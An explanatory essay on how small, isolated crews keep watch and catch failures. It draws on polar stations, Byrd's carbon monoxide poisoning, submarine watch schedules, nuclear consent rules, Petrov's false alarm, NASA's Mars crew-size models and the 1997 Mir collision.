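A crew can have the same weakness in particular jobs. If only one person at a winter station can repair the generators, nobody can cover for that person, however large the crew is.

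### How far these tests resemble a watch

Small studies are especially likely to miss the rare person who declines badly. If that happens to one isolated person in ten, a study of ten people has a 35 percent chance of including none (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). Even when a study does find one, the rate remains very uncertain. Mars-500 had one impaired man in a crew of six, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 60 percent.

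These crews were all male except in HERA, where 17 of the 32 people were women. Most crew members had passed medical and psychological screening, so the results are a better guide to astronauts than to the officers of a small cargo ship. Screening did not prevent the problems in Mars-500, where space agencies had chosen the crew.

The tests are a more serious limitation. The Mars-500 vigilance test showed a signal every few seconds for three minutes, whereas the signals in Mackworth's clock test came minutes apart on average. A three-minute test can detect sleep loss, but it ends before most of the vigilance decrement appears. Even the 14-minute test at Maitri kept people busy, because they had to press a key for every letter except X.

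Abeln and colleagues chose games partly because, in their experience, isolated volunteers lose the motivation to keep repeating dull tests. This was a sensible way to keep people in the study, but an operator monitoring a reliable machine cannot swap that dull task for a game. Results from games that hold people's interest may therefore overstate how well isolated people perform on a quiet watch.

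None of the tests asked anyone to catch the errors of an automatic system that was usually right, so they don't measure automation complacency. *Brains in space* also points out that most sealed-habitat experiments last less than 60 days and lack the unpredictability and danger of real expeditions. It is fair to conclude that healthy, screened people can usually still perform short mental tasks after months of isolation, but how well they would monitor a machine alone remains unknown.

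### Richard Byrd at Advance Base

In 1934, the American explorer Richard Byrd tried to spend the Antarctic winter alone in a one-room hut buried in the ice. The hut, Advance Base, was a weather station 123 miles south of Little America, where the rest of his expedition spent the winter. According to PBS's *Alone on the Ice* (1999), a documentary with historians and members of the expedition, Byrd had planned the post for two or three men but had privately thought of going alone. Delays then prevented the expedition from moving enough equipment for three.

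Byrd's colleagues left him there on 28 March. In *Rear-Admiral Byrd*, a newspaper account from that October, he recalled being busy and happy for several weeks, with books and a phonograph for his free time. But about six weeks into his stay, he found he could not concentrate. Words ran together as he read, his eyes hurt and he had a mild headache, according to a manual for Antarctic personnel quoted by the maritime museum Mystic Seaport. He suspected the stove, found loose joints and a blocked pipe, fixed them and soon felt better.

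But his generator's exhaust was also leaking carbon monoxide. Two faults were causing the same symptoms, and repairing one relieved them enough to hide the other. Such faults are hard to diagnose in any highly integrated system, and the gas was already impairing Byrd's mind. The generator also powered his radio, so calling for help exposed him to more fumes. In June, according to United Press Association's *Byrd's Narrow Escape*, he grew dizzy during a radio conversation, cut it short and switched off the motor. He did not explain why until a later call.

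Even then he hid how ill he was. PBS dates his collapse to about the end of May. On 21 June he told Little America that he wanted to come home early and that fumes had made him feel a little "rocky", then signed off with his usual "Cheerio". In his diary from around that time, he described deciding not to call for help. Press' *Byrd Ill for Weeks* (1934) reported that Thomas Poulter, one of his rescuers, thought Byrd was too proud to ask and did not want men to risk a winter journey for him.

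The men at Little America worked it out from how he used the radio. He missed scheduled contacts, had trouble staying on the air, and sent Morse code that was almost impossible to read. The radio link worked somewhat like a watch alarm, but it also picked up poor performance, which a button or movement sensor would miss.

Byrd had weakened this safeguard before he left. He told his men not to attempt a rescue before full daylight returned. He also warned them that he was no radio operator, so the radio might fail, and that this "should not be any cause for worry". The men could therefore attribute missed contacts to radio trouble. When they did become concerned, they argued over whether to go.

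A tractor party set out on 20 July, about seven weeks after his collapse, but turned back at a field of crevasses. Engine trouble ended a second attempt. A third party left on 8 August, reached him three days later and found him thin and weak but alive. People at a distance had noticed the problem, but it took them another three weeks to get anyone to the hut.

### What a single case can show

Byrd's winter is poor evidence that solitude damages attention, because he was also poisoned, cold, in pain and short of sleep. Carbon monoxide could by itself explain his confusion. His first weeks might be better evidence of what solitude does, but the main source for them is his own account, and he had a heroic reputation to protect.

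Byrd's winter also cannot show how often a person alone gets into such trouble. People remember it partly because it nearly killed him, while a solitary stay that went well would attract less attention. As with ship accidents, estimating the risk would require counting the uneventful stays too.

One case can show that a failure is possible, which is enough to justify planning for it. Byrd's companions could not rely on him to report his own condition, first because he did not know what was wrong and later because he did not want to tell them. A remote team could avoid depending on the operator's judgement by scheduling contacts that include a short task with a known normal score, and by agreeing beforehand what to do if the operator misses a contact or scores badly. Mars-500 supports this approach, since its weekly tests identified the man who was short of sleep.

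The case also bears on where to put a second person. A companion in the hut could have cooked, kept the stove going and perhaps pressed Byrd to call for help. But the companion would have breathed the same fumes and might have become confused at the same time, an extreme case of correlated misses. The men at Little America could still recognise that something was wrong because they were not exposed to the fumes, but they were too far away to open a door or switch off the generator.

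## Submarines: small crews, broken sleep and shared authority

The crew of a submerged submarine is as cut off as the crew of a polar station in winter, but it also has to steer the vessel, run its reactor and listen for other vessels around the clock. In 2011 about 100 men spent 70 days aboard the French missile submarine *Téméraire* without telephone, internet or daylight. *Sleeping under the Ocean* (Trousselard, Leger and colleagues, 2015) describes how three teams shared the work in four-hour watches, on a schedule that repeated every three days. The lighting imitated day and night, with sixteen hours of bright light and eight of dim, mostly red light.

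Submarine studies help show how people cope when they have to keep watch around the clock for weeks on badly timed sleep. They do not measure how a lone operator performs, because several people share each watch.

### Three teams and an 18-hour day

American submarines have room for only three watch teams. If the teams take turns, the schedule repeats every 12 hours with four-hour watches, every 18 hours with six-hour watches and every 24 hours with eight-hour watches. In all three cases, each sailor averages eight hours on watch per day.

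Until the early 1960s, US Navy submariners worked four hours on and eight off, according to the *Special Crew Rest Edition* of the submarine force's CSL-CSP FON Newsletter. The Navy then moved to six on and twelve off. Fox News reported in 2014 that the Navy had capped watches at six hours partly to limit fatigue among the sailors running the reactors.

On the 18-hour schedule, each watch starts six hours earlier by the clock than the last. A sailor whose first watch starts at midnight starts the next at 18:00, then at noon, then at 06:00, and is back to midnight after three days. The body clock cannot keep up with this schedule, because the shortest day to which people can adjust is about 22 hours, according to *Circadian misalignment on submarines and other non-24-h environments* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2020). The paper cites measurements of melatonin, a hormone that rises at night, in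 20 crew members living on the 18-hour schedule aboard an American missile submarine. Their melatonin cycle averaged 24.35 hours, which means a sailor's body clock runs 21 minutes later each day, or about ten hours later after a month. Some watches inevitably fall in the sailor's biological night, and the drift makes it hard to predict which.

In experiments from the late 1960s, twelve men stood rotating four-hour watches, and the share of signals they detected varied by 13 percent between the high and low points of their daily cycle. Their false alarms did not vary significantly, which suggests that at the low points they were less able to see the signals, not merely more reluctant to report them.

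### What the comparisons found

In *Effects of Three Watchstanding Schedules on Submariner Physiology, Performance and Mood* (2003), Miller, Dyche and colleagues had nine submariners live in a Texas laboratory for three eight-day stays. In one stay the submariners followed the Navy's 18-hour schedule. In another they stood the midnight-to-four and noon-to-four watches of a traditional ship. The third schedule fit four six-hour watches into two days and left the next day free.

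The men got more good-quality sleep on the compressed schedule than on the other two, at least in the second half of each stay. Yet the 18-hour schedule did not significantly slow their reactions. The only clear difference on a ten-minute vigilance test was between the compressed schedule and the third. Measured against each stay's baseline, the men were about 26 milliseconds slower on the compressed schedule despite the better sleep, a tenth of their normal response time.

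This result is only weak evidence that the 18-hour day is harmless. All nine men followed the schedules in the same order, with the 18-hour one last, and they were still learning the tests. Their average score on one simulated job rose by 27 percent between the first stay and the third. Miller and colleagues subtracted a fresh baseline for each stay, which removes only part of that effect. The attacks of 11 September 2001 also happened during the second stay, and the men heard about them at once. Each schedule also lasted only six days, too short for a body clock to drift by more than about two hours.

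The compressed schedule's advantage did not last either. In a test cited by Trousselard and colleagues, 40 American submariners slept less on this schedule than on the 18-hour day.

The Navy eventually chose eight hours on and sixteen off, which Miller and colleagues had recommended for sea trials but had not tested. This schedule lets sailors work and sleep at the same hours every day without adding a fourth team. Captain Steven Wechsler, who commanded the Navy's submarine medical laboratory, told reporters that longer and steadier sleep could offset the fatigue of two more hours on watch. That is plausible, since most of the decline in vigilance comes early in a watch. Crew members who tried a 24-hour schedule on the missile submarine USS Maryland also reported favourably on their energy and morale.

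Guo and colleagues write that the Navy ordered every submarine to switch to a 24-hour watch schedule by December 2014. The State of Connecticut's *Submariners On New 24-Hour Watch Schedule* (2015) instead describes a force-wide transition that began in the spring under Vice Admiral Michael Connor.

Sailors do not seem to sleep longer on the 24-hour schedule. In *Life onboard a submarine*, Chabal, Markwald and Chinoy (2024) followed 58 sailors on it for 30 days. Wrist monitors recorded an average of 6.6 hours of sleep a day, whereas Miller and colleagues cite about seven hours for crews on the old schedule. The sailors' estimated body clocks shifted towards their watch schedules over the weeks, but they rated their sleep as poor and their mood had fallen by the end. The study had no comparison group, and its performance scores were projected from the sleep data, so it cannot show whether the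 crew noticed more on the 24-hour schedule.

Hours of sleep alone are also a poor guide to performance. *The impact of a 20‐h rotating watch schedule* (Erez, Lieberman and colleagues, 2024) found that 20 Israeli submariners slept 8.3 hours a day, but in pieces averaging 3.7 hours. On the watches between 17:00 and midnight, they more often responded before the signal appeared.

Aboard Téméraire, 19 men slept about 6.8 hours on a night in the third week and 6.5 on a night in the eighth, a difference that could be chance. The researchers chose nights when the men could spend a full eight hours in bed, and they did not test reaction time. The men still slept about as long on such a night in the eighth week, which is reassuring, but we can infer little from this about their alertness at four in the morning.

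In *The sleep, circadian, and cognitive performance consequences of watchkeeping schedules in submariners*, Marando, Lushington and colleagues (2023) reviewed 13 studies and found that sleep averaged between 5.5 and 7.9 hours whatever the schedule. Body clocks were more misaligned on schedules that did not fit into 24 hours, and longer breaks between watches were associated with better performance on mental tests. They favoured schedules of four hours on and eight off, or eight on and sixteen off. They also called for tests of problem-solving and decision-making, which an operator needs once a fault has appeared. The evidence that a 24-hour day keeps body clocks better aligned is therefore strong, but the evidence that it helps crews catch failures is much weaker. The Navy did not need strong evidence to justify the change to a 24-hour day because it required no extra people.

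### Project 705: replacing crew with automation

The Soviet Navy tried a more radical remedy and removed the posts. Its Project 705 attack submarines, known in NATO as the Alfa class, entered service from 1971. The navy planned eight and completed seven. Each carried about 30 people. The usual figures are 31 for the class and 30 for the lead boat, K-64. Some accounts describe the whole crew as officers, while others include a few warrant officers.

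The Sierra class that followed carried 61 or 72 people, depending on the version, and American attack submarines of the 1970s carried more than 100. Size explains part of the gap. The first version of the Sierra displaced 8,300 tons submerged and the Alfa 3,200, so the Alfa had about ten people per thousand tons and the Sierra about seven. But some jobs don't grow with tonnage, since a submarine of any size needs one helm. Neither total crew nor crew per ton therefore shows how many people automation saved.

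The designers put the controls for steering, navigation, sonar, weapons, reactor and turbines in a single room, and the machinery spaces were normally unmanned. Accounts of the class commonly give the watch as eight officers. Three such watches would take up 24 of the 31 people aboard, leaving seven for command, cooking, medical care and everything else.

That left few people for repairs. On a larger submarine, off-watch technicians can take apart a pump, fight a fire or stand in for someone who is ill. The Alfa's crew left maintenance to the base, so part of the reduction in crew came from moving work ashore. An unrepaired fault could also end a patrol that a larger crew might have continued, although there is no public count of how often this happened.

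K-64 suffered a major reactor accident in 1972, within a year of entering service, and the navy scrapped it. The accident is weak evidence against small crews because the class used an experimental reactor cooled by molten lead and bismuth, which solidify if they get too cold, and more sailors would not have removed that hazard.

The crew of 14 often cited for the Alfa comes from an early proposal. No boat is known to have gone on patrol with so few. The navy reportedly added people partly to monitor the new electronics, which offset some of the crew reduction from automation.

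### Consent for nuclear weapons

A small crew also has fewer people who can object to a bad order. Nuclear forces have long treated this as a separate problem from noticing faults. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be with a nuclear weapon unless at least two authorised people are present, each able to recognise a wrong or forbidden step. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

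The most famous test of shared consent took place on the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around it. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted and could not reach Moscow. Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, recalled that Savitsky became furious and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, an American research organisation that publishes declassified documents.

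*The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) gives Orlov's account in full. In that account, Savitsky shouts "We will die, but we will sink them all", then controls his anger. He consults Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, then decides to surface.

In popular versions of this story, three officers voted and only Arkhipov refused. Orlov's passage about the decision describes a consultation, but does not give a vote count or identify who changed Savitsky's mind. Arkhipov gave a different account in a 1997 talk in Moscow, published in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He said the danger came on the surface, when an American aircraft's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. He feared that the captain might dive by reflex, and that nobody would then have asked whether the plane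 had fired at them or only near them. According to a press report held by the National Security Archive, Arkhipov played down both his own part and how close Savitsky came to firing.

Peace News compared Orlov's story with those of two other officers, Leonenko and Mikhailov. All three agreed that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the boat was submerged and then changed his mind, so the order is fairly well supported. It is plausible that Arkhipov talked him out of it, but the evidence for that is mainly Orlov's account.

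The formal rule is also uncertain. According to Peace News, Savitsky needed the consent of the other two senior officers. But on another submarine in the same deployment, a weapons security officer warned the captain that nobody could arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. Soviet records might settle this, but they were still secret when the National Security Archive assembled its collection.

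Whatever the rule was, it relied on people who shared the captain's situation. Arkhipov and Maslennikov heard the same explosions and knew as little about events on the surface, so they could easily have made the same errors. Arkhipov's rank probably helped, since a junior officer asked to agree with a furious captain may not feel free to refuse. A consent rule also would not have covered the emergency dive that Arkhipov feared, which a captain can order in seconds.

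### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. The computer reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov's orders were to pass such warnings up the chain of command. He correctly judged this one to be false. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered it.

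Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that his main reason was the small number of missiles, since he had learned to expect a massive first strike. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because the radar could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later.

The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a fault. Suppose an attack and a fault had looked equally likely until Petrov counted the missiles. If one attack in 100 would begin with so few, and nine faults in ten would show so few, then a fault becomes 90 times as likely as an attack, which still leaves about a 1 percent chance of a real attack. Petrov described a "funny feeling in my gut", and could not relax until the missiles should have landed, about 23 minutes later.

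Petrov was not alone. Another officer was shouting at him to stay calm and do his job, according to an article held by the National Security Archive. History Hit's *Stanislav Petrov* says radar operators told him they had detected no missiles. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) reports that an automatic alert had already gone to the general staff. If so, his superiors did not rely on him alone for information. He also had no authority to launch anything himself. His judgement may have prevented a disaster, but nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the warning.

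Most of these details come from interviews Petrov gave years later. He avoided what Skitka calls a commission error, but he had a reason to doubt the machine and other people to ask, which the students in her experiments did not. An officer who had seen the system give years of correct warnings might have believed this one. The case shows that a person can correctly overrule a machine under great pressure, but not how often people do.

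### Detection and consent

If a second person is there to help detect failures, either person should be able to act alone, but if the second person is there to prevent wrong actions, both must agree. These arrangements have opposite effects on the rates of missed and unnecessary actions. Suppose each person fails to take a necessary action 5 percent of the time and takes an unnecessary one 1 percent of the time, independently of the other.

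| Arrangement | Necessary action not taken | Unnecessary action taken |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 1% |
| Two people, either can act | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Two people, both must agree | 9.75% | 0.01% |

If two people each wrongly approve an action 1 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts wrong actions a hundredfold but nearly doubles the chance that nothing happens when something should. If their wrong approvals have a correlation of 0.5, both wrongly approve about 0.5 percent of the time, so requiring agreement only halves wrong actions.

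Requiring another person's consent therefore suits actions that are hard to undo and can wait, such as firing a weapon. It is a poor rule for emergency shutdowns, because delay is dangerous and an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. It could also prevent an operator from disabling the systems that detect problems. On the cargo ship Danio, the watch alarm might have stayed on if switching it off had required approval from someone ashore.

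The two uses also need different numbers of people. A second monitor has to be awake whenever the first is, which at sea takes about three more people. Someone who only has to consent can sleep until needed, so one extra person may be enough. That person will wake with sleep inertia, the impaired thinking of the first minutes after waking. The nine submariners in the Texas laboratory reported that theirs usually lasted one to 20 minutes, averaging about 11, so a decision due within five minutes needs a partner who is already awake.

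Headquarters can give the second authorization without adding anyone to the crew, but only while the communications link works, and B-59 could not reach Moscow. Planners have to decide beforehand which actions are allowed when headquarters doesn't answer. A nuclear torpedo should stay locked, but a lone operator should be able to shut down a failing reactor without permission.

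## Spaceflight: mission control as the missing crew

The captain of B-59 had to decide without hearing from Moscow, but astronauts on the International Space Station (ISS) are rarely out of contact with the ground for long. A large team there monitors the station's systems with them and diagnoses faults. On a flight to Mars, that team would be too far away to help with a fault that needed a quick answer.

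### The crew on the ground

About a dozen flight controllers work in the space station's main control room at any time, with dozens more experts in back rooms, according to NASA's *Mission Control, Houston* (2015). The controller at each console manages one subsystem, according to Van Cise in *Insights from NASA's International Space Station Mission Control*, and controllers divide their time between the console and an office where they plan and train. Three shifts cover each day, each handing over to the next. Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 to 4.9 people, so a dozen consoles need 50 to 60 people, not counting the back rooms.

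Valinia, Folta and colleagues (2023) write in *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars* that mission control has done almost all the problem-solving and decision-making in NASA's 60 years of human spaceflight. Ground staff write detailed repair instructions, and astronauts mostly replace broken units with spares instead of mending them. Valinia and colleagues estimate that a small Mars crew would have to match the results of more than 80 system experts.

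Mission control removes several of a lone operator's difficulties. All the astronauts can sleep at once because controllers are watching the station. When the power supply's voltage drops, warming the cabin and resetting the radio, specialists in each system can compare what they see. Like Byrd's companions at Little America, the controllers don't breathe the crew's air, so bad air can't impair them too. They can also operate many of the station's systems remotely.

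### Waiting for an answer

At its farthest, Mars is about 400 million kilometres from Earth, and a radio signal takes 22 minutes to cover that distance. Piontek and Luckey's *Overview of Crew Operations for Transit to Mars* describes an 850-day mission on which the longest round trip for a message is 44 minutes, excluding the time people on Earth need to work out a reply. If a leak will make the cabin uninhabitable in half an hour, even an instant reply would arrive 14 minutes too late.

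The delay also slows the diagnosis of less urgent faults, because engineers usually request one reading at a time and use each answer to choose the next. Ten such exchanges would take more than seven hours at the longest delay.

Communication with Earth may stop entirely for part of the mission, because the Sun can disrupt radio signals when it lies between the spacecraft and Earth. The disruption can last up to three weeks, according to NASA's *Expanding the Human Factors Toolbox* (2025), and could last more than two weeks in Piontek and Luckey's example. A relay spacecraft off to one side could shorten or remove the blackout, but would not reduce the signal delay.

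Experts on Earth could still help with any fault that the crew can slow down. In *Expertise and Training Considerations for Crew Complement to the Mars Vicinity*, Cannon and Sapp assume a continuous but delayed link, so the crew only has to hold off the consequences of a failure until those experts can help. They write that without the link, the crew might need even more training because it would have to solve the whole problem itself. Designers can therefore reduce the demand on the crew by giving each system a safe state that lasts for hours or days.

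### Three models of workload

In 2020, senior NASA officials asked the agency's Engineering and Safety Center for a way to compare crew sizes for Mars. *Trade Space Analyses* (Dempsey, Sargent and colleagues, 2024) reports the method and a first set of four models. Three of them use software called IMPRINT, which predicts how hard people will have to work. Two of those three simulate particular jobs task by task, and the third estimates staffing over a whole transit (Dempsey, 2024, *Humans to Mars, but How Many?*).

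The first model covers a spacewalk in which two astronauts work on the surface of Mars while colleagues in orbit give them the live support that mission control gives today. Dempsey, Sargent and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Number of Crew for Mars Against Trade Space Parameters*, took the tasks from an actual ISS spacewalk, combined several controllers' jobs into one, and simulated two and a half hours of work. They called the workload acceptable if its average stayed below 30 and the person was overloaded less than 3 percent of the time. They called it unacceptable if the average was above 40 or the person was overloaded more than 30 percent of the time, and high if it fell in between.

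| Job given to one person | Complex problem during the spacewalk | Average workload | Time in overload | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacesuit controller, as on the ISS | None | 23.0 | 2.1% | Acceptable |
| Spacesuit controller, as on the ISS | One | 24.7 | 7.6% | High |
| Flight director and the astronauts' main contact | None | 18.9 | 2.2% | Acceptable |
| Flight director and the astronauts' main contact | One | 20.8 | 3.5% | High |
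| Spacewalk, task and spacesuit controllers | None | 42.4 | 11.5% | Unacceptable |
| Spacewalk, task and spacesuit controllers | One | 52.2 | 24.0% | Unacceptable |

One person doing three specialists' jobs was overworked even when nothing complicated happened. After flight controllers and a flight director had also reviewed the results, Dempsey and colleagues concluded that two astronauts in orbit could not adequately support a spacewalk on the surface.

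That finding depends heavily on pace, because the average would fall roughly in proportion if the same work took longer. Spreading the tasks of the worst case over three and a quarter hours instead of two and a half would bring the average down to about 40, the edge of the unacceptable range. Reaching an acceptable average would require nearly four and a half hours. Crews on Mars may be able to work that slowly, since they will have weeks on the surface. But the ISS spacewalk in the model went fairly smoothly, so a spacewalk that goes badly on Mars could be busier than anything the model simulated.

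The ratings measure how busy someone is, not how likely they are to miss a fault. An ISS spacesuit controller's workload is rated "high" whenever one complex problem occurs, yet NASA already assigns that job to one person, with experts in a back room to help.

The second model simulated an astronaut operating a robotic arm on the ship, either by hand or with automatic control. Manual operation produced an unacceptably high workload for one person, and NASA concluded that the task may need two people. Lack of sleep raised the workload further and made the task take longer. Automatic control could remove the need for a second person, but the operator would then have to notice when the automation goes wrong, which a workload model does not test.

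The third model simulated a crew on a nine-month transit doing planned and unplanned work that people on the ground do for the ISS. It predicted that matching the work hours of a four-person ISS mission would take more than six people. Piontek and Luckey give the standard ISS workday as 6.5 hours of operations plus two hours of preparation and conferences, so four people supply 26 hours of operations a day and six supply 39. If the 13-hour difference is work taken over from the ground, and that work does not shrink with the crew, a crew of four would have only about 13 hours a day left for everything else, half of what it has on the ISS.

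Piontek and Luckey also point out that repair time depends on which parts fail, so planners can predict the average but not what a given mission will need. A crew just large enough for the average repair work will be short-handed on many missions, and it cannot get more people during the mission.

### Why a 98 percent success rate is too low

The fourth model deals with expertise. It uses a matrix of crew members' qualifications and the hours of training each qualification takes. It also uses the ISS failure record to estimate how often a crew would face an unforeseen failure that could quickly end the mission or kill them. NASA puts the chance of at least one such failure on the way to Mars above 99 percent.

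NASA then asked how often the crew would have to respond successfully to failures. At success rates of 90, 95 and 98 percent, the risk of losing the crew or the mission stayed above 1 percent, which NASA classes as very high. The risk fell below 0.1 percent only when the crew succeeded 99.985 percent of the time, which means mishandling about one failure in 6,700.

A simple calculation makes these numbers less mysterious. It is an illustration and not NASA's own formula. Suppose dangerous failures strike at random, with an average of μ per transit. The chance of having none is exp(−μ), so a 99 percent chance of at least one means that μ is about 4.6. Now let s be the chance that the crew handles any one failure, and treat every failed response as fatal. The average number of fatal failures is μ(1 − s), which gives

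P(loss) = 1 − exp(−μ(1 − s)).

The ISS record in Valinia and colleagues suggests a lower failure rate. They count 33 incidents from 2001 to 2019 that needed urgent diagnosis, or about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a nine-month transit would average 1.3 incidents and have a 73 percent chance of at least one, well below NASA's 99 percent. NASA may have counted a wider class of failures or a longer time in space. A new ship may also fail more often than an old one, since the ISS had three or four urgent incidents a year in its first six years. But even four a year would give only a 95 percent chance of at least one over nine months.

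| Chance of handling each failure | Loss with 4.6 failures on average | Loss with 1.3 failures on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 12% |
| 95% | 21% | 6.3% |
| 98% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| 99.985% | 0.07% | 0.02% |

The lower rate cuts the risk by about 70 percent but leaves the first three cases above NASA's 1 percent threshold. NASA's main conclusion therefore does not depend on the 99 percent figure, but it does depend heavily on the assumption that every failed response is fatal. If only one unsolved failure in ten were fatal, a crew with a 98 percent success rate and 4.6 failures would face a risk of about 0.9 percent.

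With 4.6 failures, the 85 percent success rate in the NRC example at the start would give a 50 percent chance of loss. One person who handles 90 percent of failures would face a 37 percent chance. Adding a second person with the same success rate lowers the risk to 4.5 percent if their errors are independent, but only to 16 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

Nobody could confirm by testing that a crew succeeds 99.985 percent of the time, because the crew would have to get through about 20,000 different simulated emergencies without a failure to support the claim with 95 percent confidence. The 99.985 percent figure is more useful as a warning that training alone can't make the mission safe. Engineers also have to make dangerous failures rarer, and make them develop slowly enough that the crew has time to correct a wrong first diagnosis.

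### What onboard AI could take over

All four models start from the way people work on the ISS, where procedures, spare parts and schedules are planned around a large ground staff. Engineers designing a ship for Mars could eliminate some of that work. But the ship could also be harder to run, because autonomy requires more sensors and software, which can fail too.

Valinia and colleagues propose AI to help the crew monitor data, analyse it and identify trends, along with better sensors and displays for diagnosis. Monitoring is the easiest of these tasks to hand over, because software can track the data from every console at once and has no vigilance decrement. It could relieve the astronaut in the first model who was doing three controllers' work, and Dempsey and colleagues list automating those tasks as a next step.

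Unforeseen failures are harder because nobody has written a procedure for them. An AI system could carry the ship's whole technical library and suggest causes that a crew of four would not think of. But it would rely on the same sensors as the crew, and the design documents it draws on might contain the mistake that caused the failure. It would also need power, cooling and working computers, any of which may have failed.

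The loss formula shows roughly how good such a system would have to be. A crew that faces 4.6 failures and handles 98 percent of them has an 8.8 percent risk of loss. If AI solved half of the cases that defeated the crew, the risk would fall to 4.5 percent. To bring it below 0.1 percent, AI would have to solve about 99 percent of those cases. This assumes that the AI never talks the crew out of a correct answer, but Skitka's students often let a much simpler aid do that.

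When there is time, the crew could write down its own diagnosis before looking at the AI's, and send both to Earth. In a fast emergency, the crew will have to act before Earth can reply. The AI could then help most by showing which actions are reversible, so that a wrong guess doesn't use up the only chance.

### How six became four

Cost has shaped the planned size of a Mars crew at least as much as workload has. Chaikin's historical review for the same project, *Humans to Mars, But How Many?*, traces the planned crew size from Wernher von Braun's 70 people in 1948 to four in NASA's 2021 plan. In the early 1990s, the NASA human-factors specialist Yvonne Clearwater concluded that a surface crew needed at least five people to cover the necessary skills, and perhaps seven or eight in case someone fell ill or died. The workshop she was advising settled on six.

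Around 1999 another NASA team, told to keep the mission affordable, decided that a crew of four was enough. One member objected that this reasoning relied too much on everything going well, and the team added a warning about illness and injury. In 2014 NASA managers made a crew of four a ground rule for new studies, again over objections.

The 2021 plan sends two of the four to the surface for a month and leaves two in orbit to run the ship and support the surface crew's spacewalks. In the first model, this arrangement was inadequate, at least at the pace of an ISS spacewalk. If the two in orbit sleep at different times, each is also a lone operator for hours. If they sleep at the same time, no one aboard is awake to oversee the automation.

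Cannon and Sapp studied crew size in terms of crew members' qualifications. They distinguish operators, who can make a system safe by following a procedure, from specialists, who can also deal with lesser warnings, and leads, who can work outside the procedures and are the only ones trained to handle an unforeseen failure. They found that with two years of training, an orbiting crew of six could have two leads for every core system. A crew of five could have two leads for most systems, and a crew of three could have only one for each.

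In the crew of three, each astronaut would need about 2,250 hours of training and would be the only expert on some systems. If one fell ill, nobody could take over those systems without substantial retraining. The crew also could not make an emergency spacewalk from the ship, because two would have to go outside, leaving only one to support them.

Adding a surface crew brings the range to between 6 and 14 people. But Cannon and Sapp did not account for workload, and they assumed that three people would be enough to support a spacewalk because two were not. They also left open how many people are needed to keep the systems running around the clock. Their lower figures are therefore the fewest people who could hold the necessary qualifications, and the crew may need to be larger to allow time for sleep.

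### Astronauts' attention in orbit

Crew-size models usually assume that crew members stay as capable as they were at launch. Dev, Khader and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions*, tested this with 25 astronauts, the largest published group of its kind. Each astronaut took ten short computer tests of abilities such as memory, reasoning and attention. They took the tests once before launch, twice during the flight (about a month in and about a month before coming home), and twice after landing.

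Much as in HERA and Mars-500, the astronauts showed no general decline. Early in the flight they were slower on three tests, but about as accurate as before. On a test of visual working memory they took roughly 75 milliseconds longer than their usual 550 or so. On the vigilance test they slowed by only about five milliseconds, though the difference was statistically detectable. The vigilance slowing had faded by the end of the flight, but the slowing in working memory was still there a month after landing.

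About 12 percent of individual scores during and after the flight were low, meaning at least 1.5 standard deviations below the group's average before launch. If scores followed a bell curve, about 7 percent would be that low, but scores on several of these tests do not, and Dev and colleagues found no sign that low scores were more common than in other healthy groups. Low scores were most common for speed on the working-memory test (28 percent) and on the vigilance test (20 percent).

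The astronauts also took fewer risks in a balloon-pumping game after the early part of the flight. That might make an operator quicker to shut down a doubtful system or slower to try an untested repair, but the game results don't show which.

The study's results are reassuring for six-month stays in orbit with support from mission control. The first test in space came about 29 days after launch, so it missed the days when astronauts are still adapting to weightlessness. The vigilance test lasted three minutes, as in Mars-500, and none of the tests involved supervising a machine. Dev and colleagues also cite a study of twins, one of whom spent 340 days in space. His largest declines came after landing and lasted up to six months. Evidence from one man is weak, but a Mars crew would also land after a long period of weightlessness, and would then have to do some of the mission's hardest work.

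### A collision by remote control

Short tests on calm days are weak evidence of how an astronaut will perform in an emergency. On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, commander of the Russian space station Mir, tried to dock an uncrewed Progress cargo ship by remote control. Russia wanted to know whether cosmonauts could do this by hand, partly to avoid paying for an automatic docking system made in Ukraine. Tsibliyev steered with two hand controllers while watching video from a camera on the approaching ship.

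Tsibliyev had reason to be nervous, because in a similar test in March the camera picture had failed and the cargo ship had flown past the station. Controllers suspected that the docking radar had interfered with the camera, so this time the radar was off. Without it, he had no direct reading of the ship's distance or speed. He had to judge both from the size of Mir on his screen, where the station was hard to make out against the clouds below.

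The geometry made this much harder than it sounds. As a ship approaches, the station's image grows each second by a fraction equal to the ship's speed divided by its distance from the station. At 3 metres per second, the image grows by only 0.3 percent a second at a kilometre and 3 percent a second at 100 metres. By the time the growth is easy to see, the ship is about half a minute from impact.

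Tsibliyev's crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, searched for the ship through Mir's windows but did not see it until it was close. Tsibliyev fired the braking thrusters too late. The Progress struck a solar panel and then the hull of the Spektr module at about 3 metres per second, and the station began to lose air.

Russian officials at first blamed the crew. Stress may well have affected Tsibliyev's judgement, but a working radar would probably have helped him more than being calmer. A calm pilot would have had the same poor picture and no better idea of the speed. The NRC's method also treats misleading information as a larger source of error than time pressure.

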